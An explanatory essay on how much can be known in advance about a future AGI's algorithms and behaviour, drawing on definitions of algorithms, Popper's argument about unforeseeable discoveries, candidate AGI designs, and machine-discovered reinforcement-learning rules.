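# What can be known in advance about a future AGI's algorithms, and how far its behaviour can be predicted

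## What counts as an AI's algorithm and what counts as a prediction

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the cognitive work humans can do, at about their level or above. Many of the largest AI organisations aim to build one within the next decade. It may be possible to predict some of such a system's behaviour even though nobody can yet write down the algorithm it will run. How much can be known in advance depends on what "algorithm" and "predict" mean, and people use both words loosely.

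Definitions of AGI differ in how capable a system must be. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, set the threshold at the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks. They add that current models already outperform people in many respects but are not general enough, so the first AGI will be superhuman at many tasks. Anyone who forecasts the behaviour of a "human-level" system will therefore be forecasting something more capable than themselves at some tasks.

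Informally, an algorithm is a set of instructions for carrying out a task. Long division is an example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* quotes five requirements from the computer scientist Donald Knuth: an algorithm finishes after a finite number of steps, defines each step precisely, takes zero or more inputs, gives zero or more outputs, and uses only operations so basic that a person could do them exactly with pencil and paper. An AI model on a digital computer meets the pencil-and-paper requirement, though doing all its calculations by hand would be impractical. It may not meet the requirement to finish, because an AI agent might run indefinitely. A later definition by the logician Yuri Gurevich leaves out that requirement. He describes an algorithm by its possible states, its starting states and a rule that takes each state to the next, and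 he calls the resulting sequence of states a run. The difference between an algorithm and a run of it will matter below. How to define an algorithm in general is still an open problem.

### One task, two algorithms

Suppose a clinic sees patients in order of urgency, with level 1 before level 2. Ada (level 2), Ben (level 2) and Cy (level 1) arrive in that order, and a program has to sort the list by urgency.

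Insertion sort takes the records one at a time and inserts each among those it has already sorted, moving it forward only past records with a larger number. Ben does not pass Ada, because their numbers are equal. Cy passes both. Selection sort finds the record with the smallest number and swaps it with the first record, then repeats this on the rest of the list. It swaps Cy with Ada, which puts Ada behind Ben, and then finds nothing more to change.

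| Place | Order of arrival | After insertion sort | After selection sort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada (2) | Cy (1) | Cy (1) |
| 2 | Ben (2) | Ada (2) | Ben (2) |
| 3 | Cy (1) | Ben (2) | Ada (2) |

Both programs sort the records by urgency, but they treat ties differently. Insertion sort is stable, meaning that records with equal numbers keep their original order, while this form of selection sort is not, so Ben now goes in before Ada, who came first. The programs also differ in running time, though three records are too few to show it, since each program makes three comparisons. On 1,000 records that are already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons, one for each record after the first. Selection sort rescans all the remaining records at every step, even when they are already in order, so it makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons for n records, which is 499,500 for 1,000 records.

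A mathematical function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. On lists without ties, the two programs compute the same function, so their outputs can't be used to tell them apart. On lists with ties, their outputs can differ, even though both correctly sort by urgency. Knowing the task and having a record of correct answers are therefore not enough to identify the algorithm. Neural networks, too, can solve the same task with different algorithms.

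Yanofsky (2010), in *Galois Theory of Algorithms*, distinguishes programs, algorithms and functions. Many programs implement one algorithm, and many algorithms compute one function. If Ann and Bob each write their own version of mergesort, a sorting method, they have written two programs that implement one algorithm. It is harder to say when two programs implement different algorithms. Yanofsky's earlier paper, *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, treats this as a subjective decision, and Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no precise criterion could capture the ordinary notion of sameness. For example, Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while the usual modern version uses division, which replaces several subtractions with one step. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm".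 Someone who has to run the method on a slow machine may well count them as two algorithms because the number of steps matters, but someone who needs only the underlying idea for a proof will not.

Small changes to an algorithm also add up. Quicksort splits a list around a chosen entry, and one variant chooses the median of three entries. Using five entries instead of three would hardly make it a new algorithm, and neither would using seven instead of five. But once the sample includes the whole list, finding the median is practically as hard as the sorting it was meant to help with.

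For a forecaster, "knowing the algorithm" therefore means knowing it in enough detail to determine the behaviour in question. The clinic needs to know how the program treats ties, but it can ignore the variable names.

### How training turns a design into weights

A programmer can write either sorting method line by line. Nobody writes a modern AI model that way. Developers choose an architecture, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. They also choose a body of data and a training procedure. The weights typically start out random. The training program feeds the model an example, say a stretch of text whose next word it must supply, compares the output with the right answer, and computes a number, the loss, that measures the error. It then works out for every weight which direction of change would reduce the loss, and moves the weight a little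 that way:

new weight = old weight − η × (slope of the loss with respect to that weight)

Here η is a small step size. Consider a toy model with a single weight w that outputs w times its input. The weight starts at 1, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the answer 6. The model outputs 2, so the squared error is 16 and its slope with respect to w is −16. With η = 0.05, the weight moves to 1.8, then to 2.28, and gradually approaches 3, a value that no programmer typed in.

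In the toy case, anyone can read the finished weight and see that the model multiplies by three. A large model has billions of weights, and no single one means much by itself. After the first long run over the data, developers refine the model for particular tasks, a stage called post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability come increasingly from techniques applied after initial training, such as letting a model use more computing power while it generates its output, although more computing power in initial training still helps.

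### Four things that "the algorithm of an AGI" can mean

One meaning of an AI's "algorithm" is its design: the architecture, training procedure and data. The developers know the design once they choose it, before the model exists. Outsiders know only what the developers publish. If the design that leads to AGI hasn't been invented yet, nobody knows it now.

The learned algorithm is the computation that training leaves in the weights. Just before a training run, a developer can know the design completely but the learned algorithm hardly at all, because it does not exist yet. Published statements seem to conflict on how well the developer knows it afterwards. Genewein and colleagues write of artificial intelligence that "we know its full algorithmic description, that is, its code". *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), an article by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude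 models, describes the strategies a model learns as "inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

Both statements can be true. Genewein and colleagues are explaining why people can copy an AI system, pause it or move it to another computer. A complete file of numbers is enough for that, but not for understanding the system. Blass and colleagues describe the same difficulty with far simpler machines, where a low-level program can contain so much detail that its algorithm is hard, perhaps impossible, to recover. In one of their cases, both versions of Euclid's method become the same program when written out for a very basic machine. Researchers can recover parts of a model's learned algorithm by studying its internals, but only once its weights exist.

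The run-time process is what the system computes in use, including its written reasoning, memory, tools and copies of itself. In Gurevich's terms this is a run. It depends on the inputs as well as the weights, so a different question, or a different web page fetched by a search tool, sends the same model through different states. Nobody can know all of it in advance, since some of the inputs do not exist yet. An operator can log it and read the log later, but an AGI's log may be very long. Genewein and colleagues point out that people can duplicate a digital system along with everything in its memory, so one AGI might run as a very large number of instances that pool what they learn.

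A system with a memory can have a fixed algorithm even though its experience changes how it responds. Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) distinguishes two sets of rules in a learning machine. The basic rules describe how the machine will react whatever its history, and they never change. Learning changes only a lesser set of rules, which hold temporarily. Turing suggested a parallel with the Constitution of the United States. In a deployed model whose weights stay fixed, the weights are like the constitution and the notes in its memory are more like ordinary legislation.

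Finally, the phrase can include the algorithms of successors that an AGI helps to build. Genewein and colleagues describe this recursive improvement as one possible route beyond human-level AGI, and they think a mild form, in which AI systems curate or create training data for the next generation, is plausibly under way. Each successor has its own design, learned algorithm and run-time process. People cannot know any of these until the earlier system has done its part, and a new design might appear in that system's output before any human has thought of it. A promise about how "the AGI" will behave is therefore much stronger if it implicitly covers the successors too.

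### Actions, outcomes and properties

The word "predict" needs the same treatment, and a chess program makes a convenient example.

An action prediction is a forecast of the particular steps a system will take, such as a chess program answering a move with knight to f6. The more steps a forecast covers, the less likely it is to be entirely correct. Someone who predicts each move correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, has about a 1.5% chance (0.9^40) of predicting forty moves in a row.

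An outcome prediction forecasts a result without forecasting the steps that lead to it. For example, someone can be nearly certain that a chess program will beat a particular club player and still guess most of its moves wrong. This combination is called Vingean uncertainty. The prediction depends on knowing the program's goal. If the same program were set to lose as fast as possible, its skill would be a reason to expect it to lose.

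A property prediction is a claim that everything the system does will satisfy a stated condition, such as that a chess program will never make an illegal move. Such a claim usually rests on how the program is built. If one part lists the legal moves correctly and another part can only pick from that list, the claim holds in every game. It would hold even if the second part picked at random, so it gives almost no information about who will win. A single illegal move would refute it, whereas a prediction that the program will win can still come true after the program blunders away a piece. Chess is well suited to property predictions of this kind because its rules define legality exactly.

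A forecaster who could predict every move in a game would also know the result and whether the moves were legal. Knowing the result and that the moves will be legal isn't enough to predict each move, but a forecaster who has given up on doing that may still have good grounds for the other two claims.

### Turing's ignorant teacher

Turing wanted to answer Ada Lovelace's objection that a machine can do only what people tell it to do. He proposed writing a simpler "child programme" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. He did not expect to find a good one at the first attempt, so the experimenter would teach one machine, see how well it learned, and then try another.

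Turing expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often be "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, yet still able to predict its behaviour to some extent. He contrasted this with ordinary computing, where the programmer tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment.

Turing expected this but had not shown it. He had taught one child machine a few things, by a method he thought too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He also wrote that the remark should apply most strongly to the later education of a machine that grew from a child machine "of well-tried design". Presumably the teacher can predict such a machine partly because earlier machines of the same design turned out in familiar ways. The first AGI built to a new design would have no such predecessors.

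The same paper gives a contrasting example, a small program that Turing had put on the Manchester computer using only 1,000 units of storage. Given one sixteen-figure number, the program returned another within two seconds. Turing defied anyone to learn enough from its replies to predict its reply to a number not yet tried. He was arguing that failing to find the laws behind a behaviour is poor evidence that there are none. The example also shows that not knowing a program can prevent one kind of prediction but not another. Turing, who had the program, could in principle have worked out any reply beforehand by following its steps, but an observer who had only the replies had no practical way to make such an action prediction. That observer could still easily have made a property prediction, saying with some confidence that the next reply would be a sixteen-figure number and would arrive within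 two seconds.

The teacher predicts something without knowing the algorithm. The Manchester program was simple and its author knew it fully, but it was opaque to everyone watching it. What people can know about an AGI's algorithm before the system exists is therefore a separate question from what they can predict about its behaviour without that knowledge.

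## The argument that future discoveries cannot be foreseen

If the first AGI will run on a design that nobody has invented yet, there is an old argument that nobody can know that design today. It comes from the philosopher Karl Popper, who aimed it at what he called historicism, the belief that social science can find laws of history and use them to foretell where a society is heading. Marxism was one of his main targets. In the 1957 preface to his book *The Poverty of Historicism*, Popper put the case in five steps:

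1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. So historicism has an aim that it cannot achieve.

The argument depends almost entirely on the claim that the growth of knowledge is unpredictable. Popper found this claim convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, people can't know today what they will first know tomorrow. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood the internet and how it would work, it would already have been part of the knowledge of 1957, not a future discovery.

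McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, uses the economist Thomas Malthus to illustrate the argument that we cannot predict history because we cannot predict future knowledge. Malthus expected population to outrun the food supply and cause mass starvation. He could not allow for later advances in farming and population control because nobody had made them yet. McDonough adds that a forecast can undermine itself. Marx's published account of the weaknesses of capitalism was new knowledge, and capitalists could read it and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted.

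### Inventing the wheel by predicting it

The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrated the argument with a story in his 1981 book *After Virtue*. In the Old Stone Age, someone predicts that the wheel will be invented within the next ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes the rim, the hub and the spokes, then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because he has just invented it. MacIntyre argued that predicting an invention requires saying what it is, and that saying what it is amounts to inventing it.

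He restricted the claim to radically new concepts. A wheelwright can predict that someone will make a lighter wheel next year without inventing anything, because everyone already has the concept of a wheel.

The story also depends on how detailed the forecast has to be. If the forecaster had predicted only that somebody would find a way to move heavy loads without dragging them, he would have been right, but his friend would still not have known how to build a cart.

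### Is the premise true only by definition?

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't imply that there will be any. Popper counts something as future knowledge only if people lack it now, so by definition nobody has any now. The article compares him to a professor who tells his class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the right answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor's explanation is true, but it gives the class no reason to think that the exam contains such questions.

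This objection succeeds against Popper's claim to have shown by logic alone that history is unpredictable, but it does less to undermine the ordinary belief that people will make important discoveries which nobody now expects. The article accepts that belief and says its author would bet on it, on the historical grounds that people have made such discoveries many times before. Popper relied on similar grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he thought it extremely likely that the growth of knowledge would go on influencing history. That is a very general forecast about history, so his argument needs at least one forecast of the kind that its conclusion might seem to rule out.

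Popper admitted that his short argument for the premise was not a proof, but said he had a formal proof elsewhere that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results. McDonough traces the premise instead to Popper's indeterminism, his view that the world is less like a clock than like a cloud, whose shape nobody can forecast for long. Indeterminism seems to be weaker support. MacIntyre's forecaster would face the same difficulty in a world that ran like clockwork, since he would still have to describe the wheel to predict it. Clouds are also partly predictable, since people can sometimes tell from the sky that it will rain.

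Other writers have asked what kind of knowledge the forecaster claims to have. Graham Macdonald's *The Grounds for Anti-Historicism* (1995) refers to a defence of social prediction by Margaret Gilbert and Fred Berger that depends on the type of future knowledge involved. In medicine, for example, someone may have good reason to expect that researchers will learn what causes a certain disease, because several teams are close to finding it, and yet be unable to name the cause.

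Lohse (2025), in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability*, rejects a different set of arguments that social events are unpredictable in principle, including those based on chaos and the opacity of social systems. The predictions he defends are rough and probabilistic, though. One of his examples is the economist Thomas Schelling's model of neighbourhoods. Two types of agent live on a grid, and each agent moves only if too many of its neighbours, say more than 70%, are of the other type. Even with such mild preferences, the grid sorts itself into separate areas. Nobody can deduce the final pattern directly from the rule, but a computer can produce it in advance by running the rule faster than a real neighbourhood would change.

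Simulation of this kind requires a known rule, and there is none for an idea that nobody has had, so a faster computer would not have helped MacIntyre's forecaster. An uninvented design is therefore a different problem from a complicated one, because once developers have a design, they can at least build a small version and watch what it does.

### Prediction and prophecy

In the book's preface, Popper wrote that his argument ruled out forecasts of history only to the extent that new knowledge might influence the outcome. He wrote that economists, for instance, can still test a theory by predicting that certain developments will follow under certain conditions. Samuel Brittan made a stronger claim, writing that it "puts paid to all attempts at futurology", in a comment that the publisher Routledge quotes on its page for the book.

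Popper distinguished conditional predictions ("if X happens, Y will happen") from unconditional prophecies ("Y will happen"). Science can sometimes make unconditional prophecies, such as forecasts of eclipses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Popper held that this is possible because the solar system is well isolated and keeps repeating the same motions. Human society is neither isolated nor repetitive, so the success of eclipse forecasts is no reason to expect that revolutions can be forecast too.

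The physicist David Deutsch, whose theory of knowledge builds on Popper's, drew the line between prediction and prophecy differently in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. For Deutsch, a prediction is a conclusion about the future that follows from a good explanation, while a prophecy claims to know what is not yet knowable. An eclipse forecast is a prediction even though it is unconditional, whereas a forecast made in 1900 of the twentieth century's energy sources would have been a prophecy. Deutsch's point was that people in 1900 had not thought of nuclear power at all, rather than thinking it unlikely, so asking them for a probability would not have helped.

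Deutsch applied this theory of knowledge to AGI in "Creative Blocks", a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*. He argued that building an AGI requires a breakthrough in philosophy, an explanation of how minds create new explanations, and that without it nobody can say which programs have that ability. He thought it plausible that only one idea was missing, though it would have to be one of the best ideas ever. If he is right, a description of the first AGI's design written today is a prophecy, and so is a confident date for its arrival, because the date depends on when somebody has the idea. The argument would also apply to the AGI once it was built, because a system that creates new explanations will have ideas that nobody can state beforehand.

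Deutsch's readers disagree about how widely this argument applies. Brett Hall, who presents a podcast about Deutsch's work, wrote that all predictions involving people are prophecies. Masrani, in *Can We Predict Human Behaviour?*, replies that people make such predictions all the time. He predicts, for example, that his landlord will be upset if he stops paying the rent. He adds that Popper's argument concerns only the future course of history, so it does not rule out forecasts of particular events under stated conditions, such as the rate of inflation in Argentina after a specified policy change.

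Masrani also offers a proof by contradiction. If every prediction about people were wrong, reversing any of them would give a correct one. This refutes the claim that such predictions are always false, but Hall could still claim that they are never well founded, since a prediction can be true by luck, like a correct guess about a coin toss. The landlord prediction is a better counterexample because Masrani has good grounds for it and it doesn't require guessing what anyone will discover.

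### The argument restated for AGI

Applied to an AGI's design, the argument has three steps:

1. The design of the first AGI depends on an idea that nobody has had.
2. To state the idea now would be to have it now.
3. So nobody can state the design now.

The conclusion follows if both premises are true, but the first may well be false. The needed ideas may already be in print, even if nobody has recognised them, and researchers disagree about whether present methods are enough. By the late 1980s, researchers had published the basic method that developers still use to adjust a model's weights. Someone in 1990 could have described it, but would have had little reason to pick it out from all the other methods in the journals. For a forecaster in that position, picking out the right ideas is hard but logically possible.

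Popper's argument also applies only if nobody has had the missing idea yet. If a company has worked out the design and kept it secret, outsiders can't state it because they haven't been told.

The premise that stating an idea means having it is close to a truism for complete statements but much less secure for partial ones. *Popper and the Course of History* mentions people at the start of the twentieth century who predicted television without understanding how to make a set. The article doesn't rely on this example because its author prefers the objection about definitions, but the example may be more useful for AGI. Having an idea is also different from knowing that it will work. Someone could write down the right design tomorrow as one guess among fifty, and nobody would know it was right until somebody built it.

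The word "now" also limits the conclusion. Popper's argument no longer applies once somebody has the idea, and developers must choose a design before they can train a system with it. The argument therefore gives no reason to think that the design will still be unknown when the first AGI starts running, though what training will leave in the weights is a separate question.

### Foreseeing part of a discovery

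The best-known case of a partly foreseen discovery is the Russian chemist Dmitri Mendeleev's prediction of new elements. He arranged the known elements by atomic weight, so that elements with similar properties fell into the same group, and he left gaps where no known element fitted. In 1871 he described the elements that should fill some of the gaps. He expected the one below silicon to have an atomic weight of about 72 and a density of about 5.5 grams per cubic centimetre. Clemens Winkler found it in 1886 and named it germanium. Its atomic weight is 72.6 and its density is 5.3.

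Mendeleev got the numbers for germanium nearly right by looking at the elements around its gap in his table. He had no sample of it and didn't know which ore contained it. He also didn't know why his table worked, since the explanation depends on the structure of the atom, which nobody then understood.

In the 1840s, the planet Uranus was straying from its calculated orbit, and John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each worked out where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. In 1846 Johann Galle looked and found Neptune close to the calculated position. Le Verrier later tried the same method on Mercury, whose orbit also showed a small discrepancy, and proposed another unseen planet, but it did not exist. Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity, published in 1915, explained the discrepancy, and Le Verrier could not have worked out what that theory would contain from his calculations.

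The successful predictions came where existing knowledge showed what kind of thing was missing. Mercury's orbit also seemed to show this, but explaining it took a new theory of gravity. Mendeleev similarly failed to foresee a whole group of elements, the noble gases. His 1871 table had no column for them, and chemists isolated the first, argon, in 1894.

Some constraints on a future AGI's design are already known. By definition, the system must be able to do most of the cognitive work that humans do, so it will need some way of coping with unfamiliar tasks. It must also run on hardware that somebody can build and power. These constraints apply to any design, including one nobody has thought of, but they are much looser than those Mendeleev used to predict undiscovered elements. He could interpolate between the measured properties of neighbouring elements, whereas there is no comparable table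 for unknown architectures.

### Leaving a share for "something else"

A forecaster can also spread probability over the designs that people have already proposed and reserve some for a design that is not on the list. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives design A a 50% chance of being the first to reach AGI, design B 20%, and "something else" 30%. She wants to know whether people will be able to copy the system exactly from one computer to another. She thinks this is 99% likely under A and 95% likely under B. Those two cases contribute

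0.50 × 0.99 + 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.685

She may have no idea how likely exact copying is under "something else", so that probability could be anything from 0 to 1. Her overall probability therefore lies between 68.5% and 98.5%, a range as wide as the share she gave to "something else". If she had given it only 5%, her ignorance about unknown designs could have changed the answer by at most five percentage points.

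Deutsch would presumably object that no explanation yields the 30%, which is a fair complaint. She could check how often earlier lists of candidates left out the eventual winner, but such cases are few and it is hard to say which ones resemble hers. To revise the 30% properly in light of new evidence, she would also have to estimate how likely that evidence would be if the answer were something nobody has conceived of. The figure will therefore always rest partly on judgement. Even so, a rough figure is more informative than leaving unknown designs out, which amounts to giving them a probability of zero.

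None of the objections overturns the conclusion that nobody can write out a discovery in full before somebody makes it. But people who make forecasts about AGI seldom claim to have done so. They usually predict when it will arrive, what it will be able to do or what it will try to achieve. Herbert Marcuse raised a similar problem in *Historical Laws*, his review of Popper's book, where he complained that he often couldn't tell who had actually held the theory Popper was criticizing. Some forecasts about AGI may be poorly supported, but a critic has to examine the evidence for each one to show that.

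## Which designs an AGI might have, and how open the question is

Some researchers expect the first AGI to be an extended version of today's language models. Others expect a system built around an explicit model of the world, or one that learns the way a brain does. AI systems might also find a design that no person has proposed.

### Extending today's models

A large language model (LLM) takes a stretch of text and computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Almost all LLMs use the transformer, an architecture that compares each token with the ones before it. Google researchers published it in 2017.

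According to Genewein and colleagues, developers pretrain a large transformer on human-written text, then use reinforcement learning (RL) in some stages of post-training. In RL, the model tries different behaviours, and training strengthens those that earned more reward. Developers then freeze the weights. In use, the model can write out its reasoning at length, look up documents and run other programs.

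An AGI built on a language model would still generate one token at a time, running inside a larger program that supplies memory and tools. If asked why a factory's output had fallen, it might write a plan, query the production records, read the result and revise the plan. If its weights stayed frozen, it would have to write down what it worked out in order to use it later.

Genewein and colleagues report a "relatively broad consensus" that the current approach is not enough for AGI. Researchers are trying to give models much longer memory, the ability to keep learning after release, and better decision-making in interactive settings. Memory is hard to extend because current models compare every token with itself and all earlier ones. The number of comparisons therefore grows with the square of the text's length, from about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens to about 2 million for 2,000. Newer architectures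 such as Mamba avoid this growth.

People who expect this route to succeed can point to the steady growth of its inputs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that computing power per dollar rises about 1.5-fold a year, spending on hardware 2.5-fold, and the efficiency of algorithms threefold. Together, these increase "effective compute" 11.25-fold a year, which they round down to tenfold. Most of the efficiency gains came from many small changes, so the trend has not depended on regular breakthroughs. But if each tenfold increase in effective compute adds only the same amount of ability, progress will be steady but slow.

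### Planning with a world model

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, expects AGI to need a different design. He proposes a system that learns a world model, an internal representation of how its actions affect its surroundings, largely from video and other sensory data. To act, the system would predict the results of several possible courses of action and choose the one that best meets its objectives.

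Suppose a robot has to carry a full cup across a room. Its world model predicts that walking fast takes 5 seconds with a 30% chance of a spill, and that walking slowly takes 20 seconds with a 2% chance. If the designers count a spill as 100 seconds of delay, the fast walk comes to 5 + 0.30 × 100 = 35 seconds and the slow walk to 20 + 0.02 × 100 = 22 seconds. The robot picks the lower total and walks slowly, even if nobody has ever shown it how to carry a cup.

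LeCun's main reason is that text leaves out much of what people and animals learn by watching and acting. Fortune (2025) quotes him saying that nobody will reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs". Systems with learned world models already exist. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* presents one, Dreamer, which is an attempt at a single RL algorithm that can master new kinds of task without the expert tuning RL algorithms usually need. Control tasks are still very different from most human cognitive work.

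An LLM may also learn a world model without anyone building one in, because a system that represents how cups and floors behave can predict text about them more easily. So part of the disagreement is over whether training on text and tasks will produce a good enough world model by itself.

### Learning the way a brain does

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks that LLMs will stop improving before they reach AGI. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"*, from around the start of 2026, he argues that the human brain runs a "yet-to-be-invented" form of model-based reinforcement learning. He thinks the cortex and several other regions start with no useful content and learn from experience, while the hypothalamus and brainstem supply the rewards. For example, a cook who burns a sauce revises her expectations about the stove and becomes less likely to leave the pan. A brain-like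 AGI would learn in both ways for as long as it ran. Its programmers would have to write the reward function, the part of the code that determines what counts as good or bad for it.

The brain is the only known system that has produced science and industry from scratch, which is a good reason to think something like its algorithm would be enough for AGI. Byrnes adds that engineers would need to reproduce only the learning algorithm, which is far simpler than everything an adult has learned with it. They could also leave out parts of the brain, since some people born without a cerebellum hold ordinary jobs.

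However, nobody can yet write the algorithm down, and many evolutionary psychologists, such as Steven Pinker, would reject the claim that the cortex learns from scratch. Byrnes forecasts superintelligent AI of this type in 5 to 25 years, though he says it could take more or less time.

He argues that LLMs' abilities come overwhelmingly from imitating people, so they can't work things out far beyond what people have already done. For example, he says no LLM could found a company and build it up over years to $1 billion in annual revenue without human help. Genewein and colleagues list newer results that count against the general claim, including a proof by OpenAI's systems about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. If the proof is correct and new, the systems had no human proof to imitate. It is weaker evidence about whether an LLM could build such a company, which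 would require good decisions over several years.

### Evolutions and paradigm shifts

Genewein and colleagues divide possible design changes into evolutions of the current paradigm and paradigm shifts. They count a change as an evolution if a large research community is already working on it with the biggest models, as with longer memory and continual learning. They expect AGI to need some of these changes. A paradigm shift is more dramatic, such as a completely new architecture or optimisation procedure, and will probably come when researchers can get no further with the current paradigm. Genewein and colleagues call predicting true paradigm shifts and their effects "near impossible".

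If AGI develops gradually from existing methods, an outsider can follow its progress by reading papers and seeing which methods developers adopt. Outsiders would have much less to follow before a paradigm shift, although a long stall in existing methods would be a hint.

The boundary between evolution of the current paradigm and a shift to a new one is blurry. Genewein and colleagues list explicit world models as a possible paradigm shift, but they also discuss adding world models to AI agents as part of the current paradigm's evolution. They list RL-based pretraining as another possible shift, yet report that later training stages, which often use RL, have started to match or exceed pretraining in computing power. A series of gradual changes might therefore produce a system that people would have called a new paradigm if it had appeared all at once.

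Their examples of shifts also include computing with artificial neurons that fire in spikes, as biological neurons do. Popper's argument doesn't cover such shifts, because people have already thought of them, but forecasters still don't know whether any will work at scale.

### What researchers think about scaling

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published the results of a survey of researchers in March 2025. According to TechSpot, 475 people responded, and 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that adding more computing power and data to current models would lead to AGI. Fortune instead quotes the approach as "scaling up current approaches". The Decoder reports that 60% expected human-like thinking to require at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning they manipulate explicit symbols by rules, as a theorem-proving program does.

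The 76% of respondents don't necessarily expect a paradigm shift. Someone who expects an LLM with continual learning and a better memory to become an AGI could consistently answer "very unlikely", because those additions go beyond scaling. The survey is also more than a year old, and the leading systems have changed a great deal since. Respondents might answer differently today, though it isn't obvious in which direction.

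Both sides also have something at stake. Fortune points out that confident predictions of AGI help companies justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. Academics who have spent their careers on other methods presumably have a reason to hope that scaling will fail.

### How guesses from 2016 look now

We can judge today's lists of candidate designs by looking at older ones. In November 2016, before the transformer existed, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that people might build what he called prosaic AGI, a system that matches human abilities without any fundamentally new ideas about how intelligence works. It would use learning algorithms like those of the time, with far more computing power and plenty of adjustment. He gave this a probability of more than 10%. He also thought that someone asked in 1990 to describe how an AGI might work could easily have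 given the same family of designs a probability of 10–20%.

Christiano's guess looks better now than when he made it. The leading systems are neural networks trained with methods he would have recognised, at a far larger scale. He expected superhuman prosaic AGI to come from RL, which now has a large role, but his argument didn't describe pretraining on human text first. It isn't clear that his prediction has come true, because these systems may still need a new idea to reach AGI, and people could disagree about whether the transformer counts as one.

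How much the past decade should raise his estimate depends on how much more likely today's systems were to appear in a world where prosaic AGI is possible and comes first than in a world where that is false. If his estimate was exactly 10%, or odds of 1 to 9, then a ratio of five raises it to about 36% (5 to 9), and a ratio of twenty raises it to about 69% (20 to 9). Much of the present disagreement is about this ratio. Someone who thinks LLMs would have become impressive even if they were bound to stall later will put it close to 1.

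LeCun made another well-known guess in a talk in December 2016. He compared intelligence to a cake, with predictive learning from raw data as the sponge, learning from labelled examples as the icing, and RL as the cherry. He anticipated the importance of pretraining, though he was more interested in predicting video than text. The comparison looks less accurate for the newest models, because RL can now take as much computing power as pretraining.

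Robin Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* described a future in which people scan human brains and run copies of them on computers before anyone builds AGI another way. Nobody has come close to running a copy of a human brain, while designed systems have improved enormously. Several researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute favoured designs based on a much deeper theory of intelligence. They did so mainly for safety reasons, so the success of systems without such a theory doesn't refute their view.

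In 2016, the better forecasters predicted a broad family of designs, but none specified the transformer. If today's forecasters do equally well, one of their candidate designs may be roughly right but leave out parts that matter for behaviour.

### A learning rule that no person wrote

The candidates so far are designs that people would invent. In DiscoRL, a Google DeepMind project, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) instead had a computer search for the update rule, the part of an RL agent's design that determines how the agent changes after experience.

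People normally write such rules as equations. In DQN, a well-known rule from DeepMind, the agent estimates the total future reward of each possible action and moves its estimate towards a target:

target = reward + γ × (highest estimated value of any action in the next state)

The number γ makes later rewards count for slightly less. If γ is 0.99, the reward is 1, and the best next action has an estimated value of 10, then the target is 10.9. An agent whose estimate was 9 will raise that estimate.

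DiscoRL has no such equation. A second neural network, the meta-network, takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions, and outputs the targets. Some of the agent's predictions have no assigned meaning, so the search can find a use for them. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Many agents then learn from it, each in its own environment. The program measures how well they do, calculates how a small change to each of the meta-network's weights would have improved their results, and adjusts the weights accordingly. After many repetitions, the researchers freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents.

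Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020) used a simpler forerunner of the method in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. They searched for a rule using only toy environments, and the rule they found also worked, to some extent, on Atari video games. For DiscoRL, researchers used 57 Atari games to find a rule called Disco57, then added two more sets of environments to find Disco103. Finding Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 of Google's specialised processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026).

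Oh and colleagues report that the rules matched or beat the best existing methods on several difficult benchmarks, including games that the search had not used. They also found that some of the predictions to which nobody had assigned a meaning indicated large upcoming rewards, while others indicated how random the agent's future choices would be.

Later tests by other researchers had more mixed results. Gaspard trained small agents with Disco103 and with DQN on six tasks, using five agents for each combination of rule and task. The table gives their average scores, where higher is better.

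| Task | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −97 | −82 |
| LunarLander | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 441 | 389 |

DQN did better on four of the six, and the difference on Seaquest is small compared with the variation between agents. Gaspard's agents were much smaller than those in the original work and trained for less time. In the Atari games, they received the console's memory contents instead of images. The results therefore don't contradict the published ones, but they show the machine-found rule isn't better everywhere.

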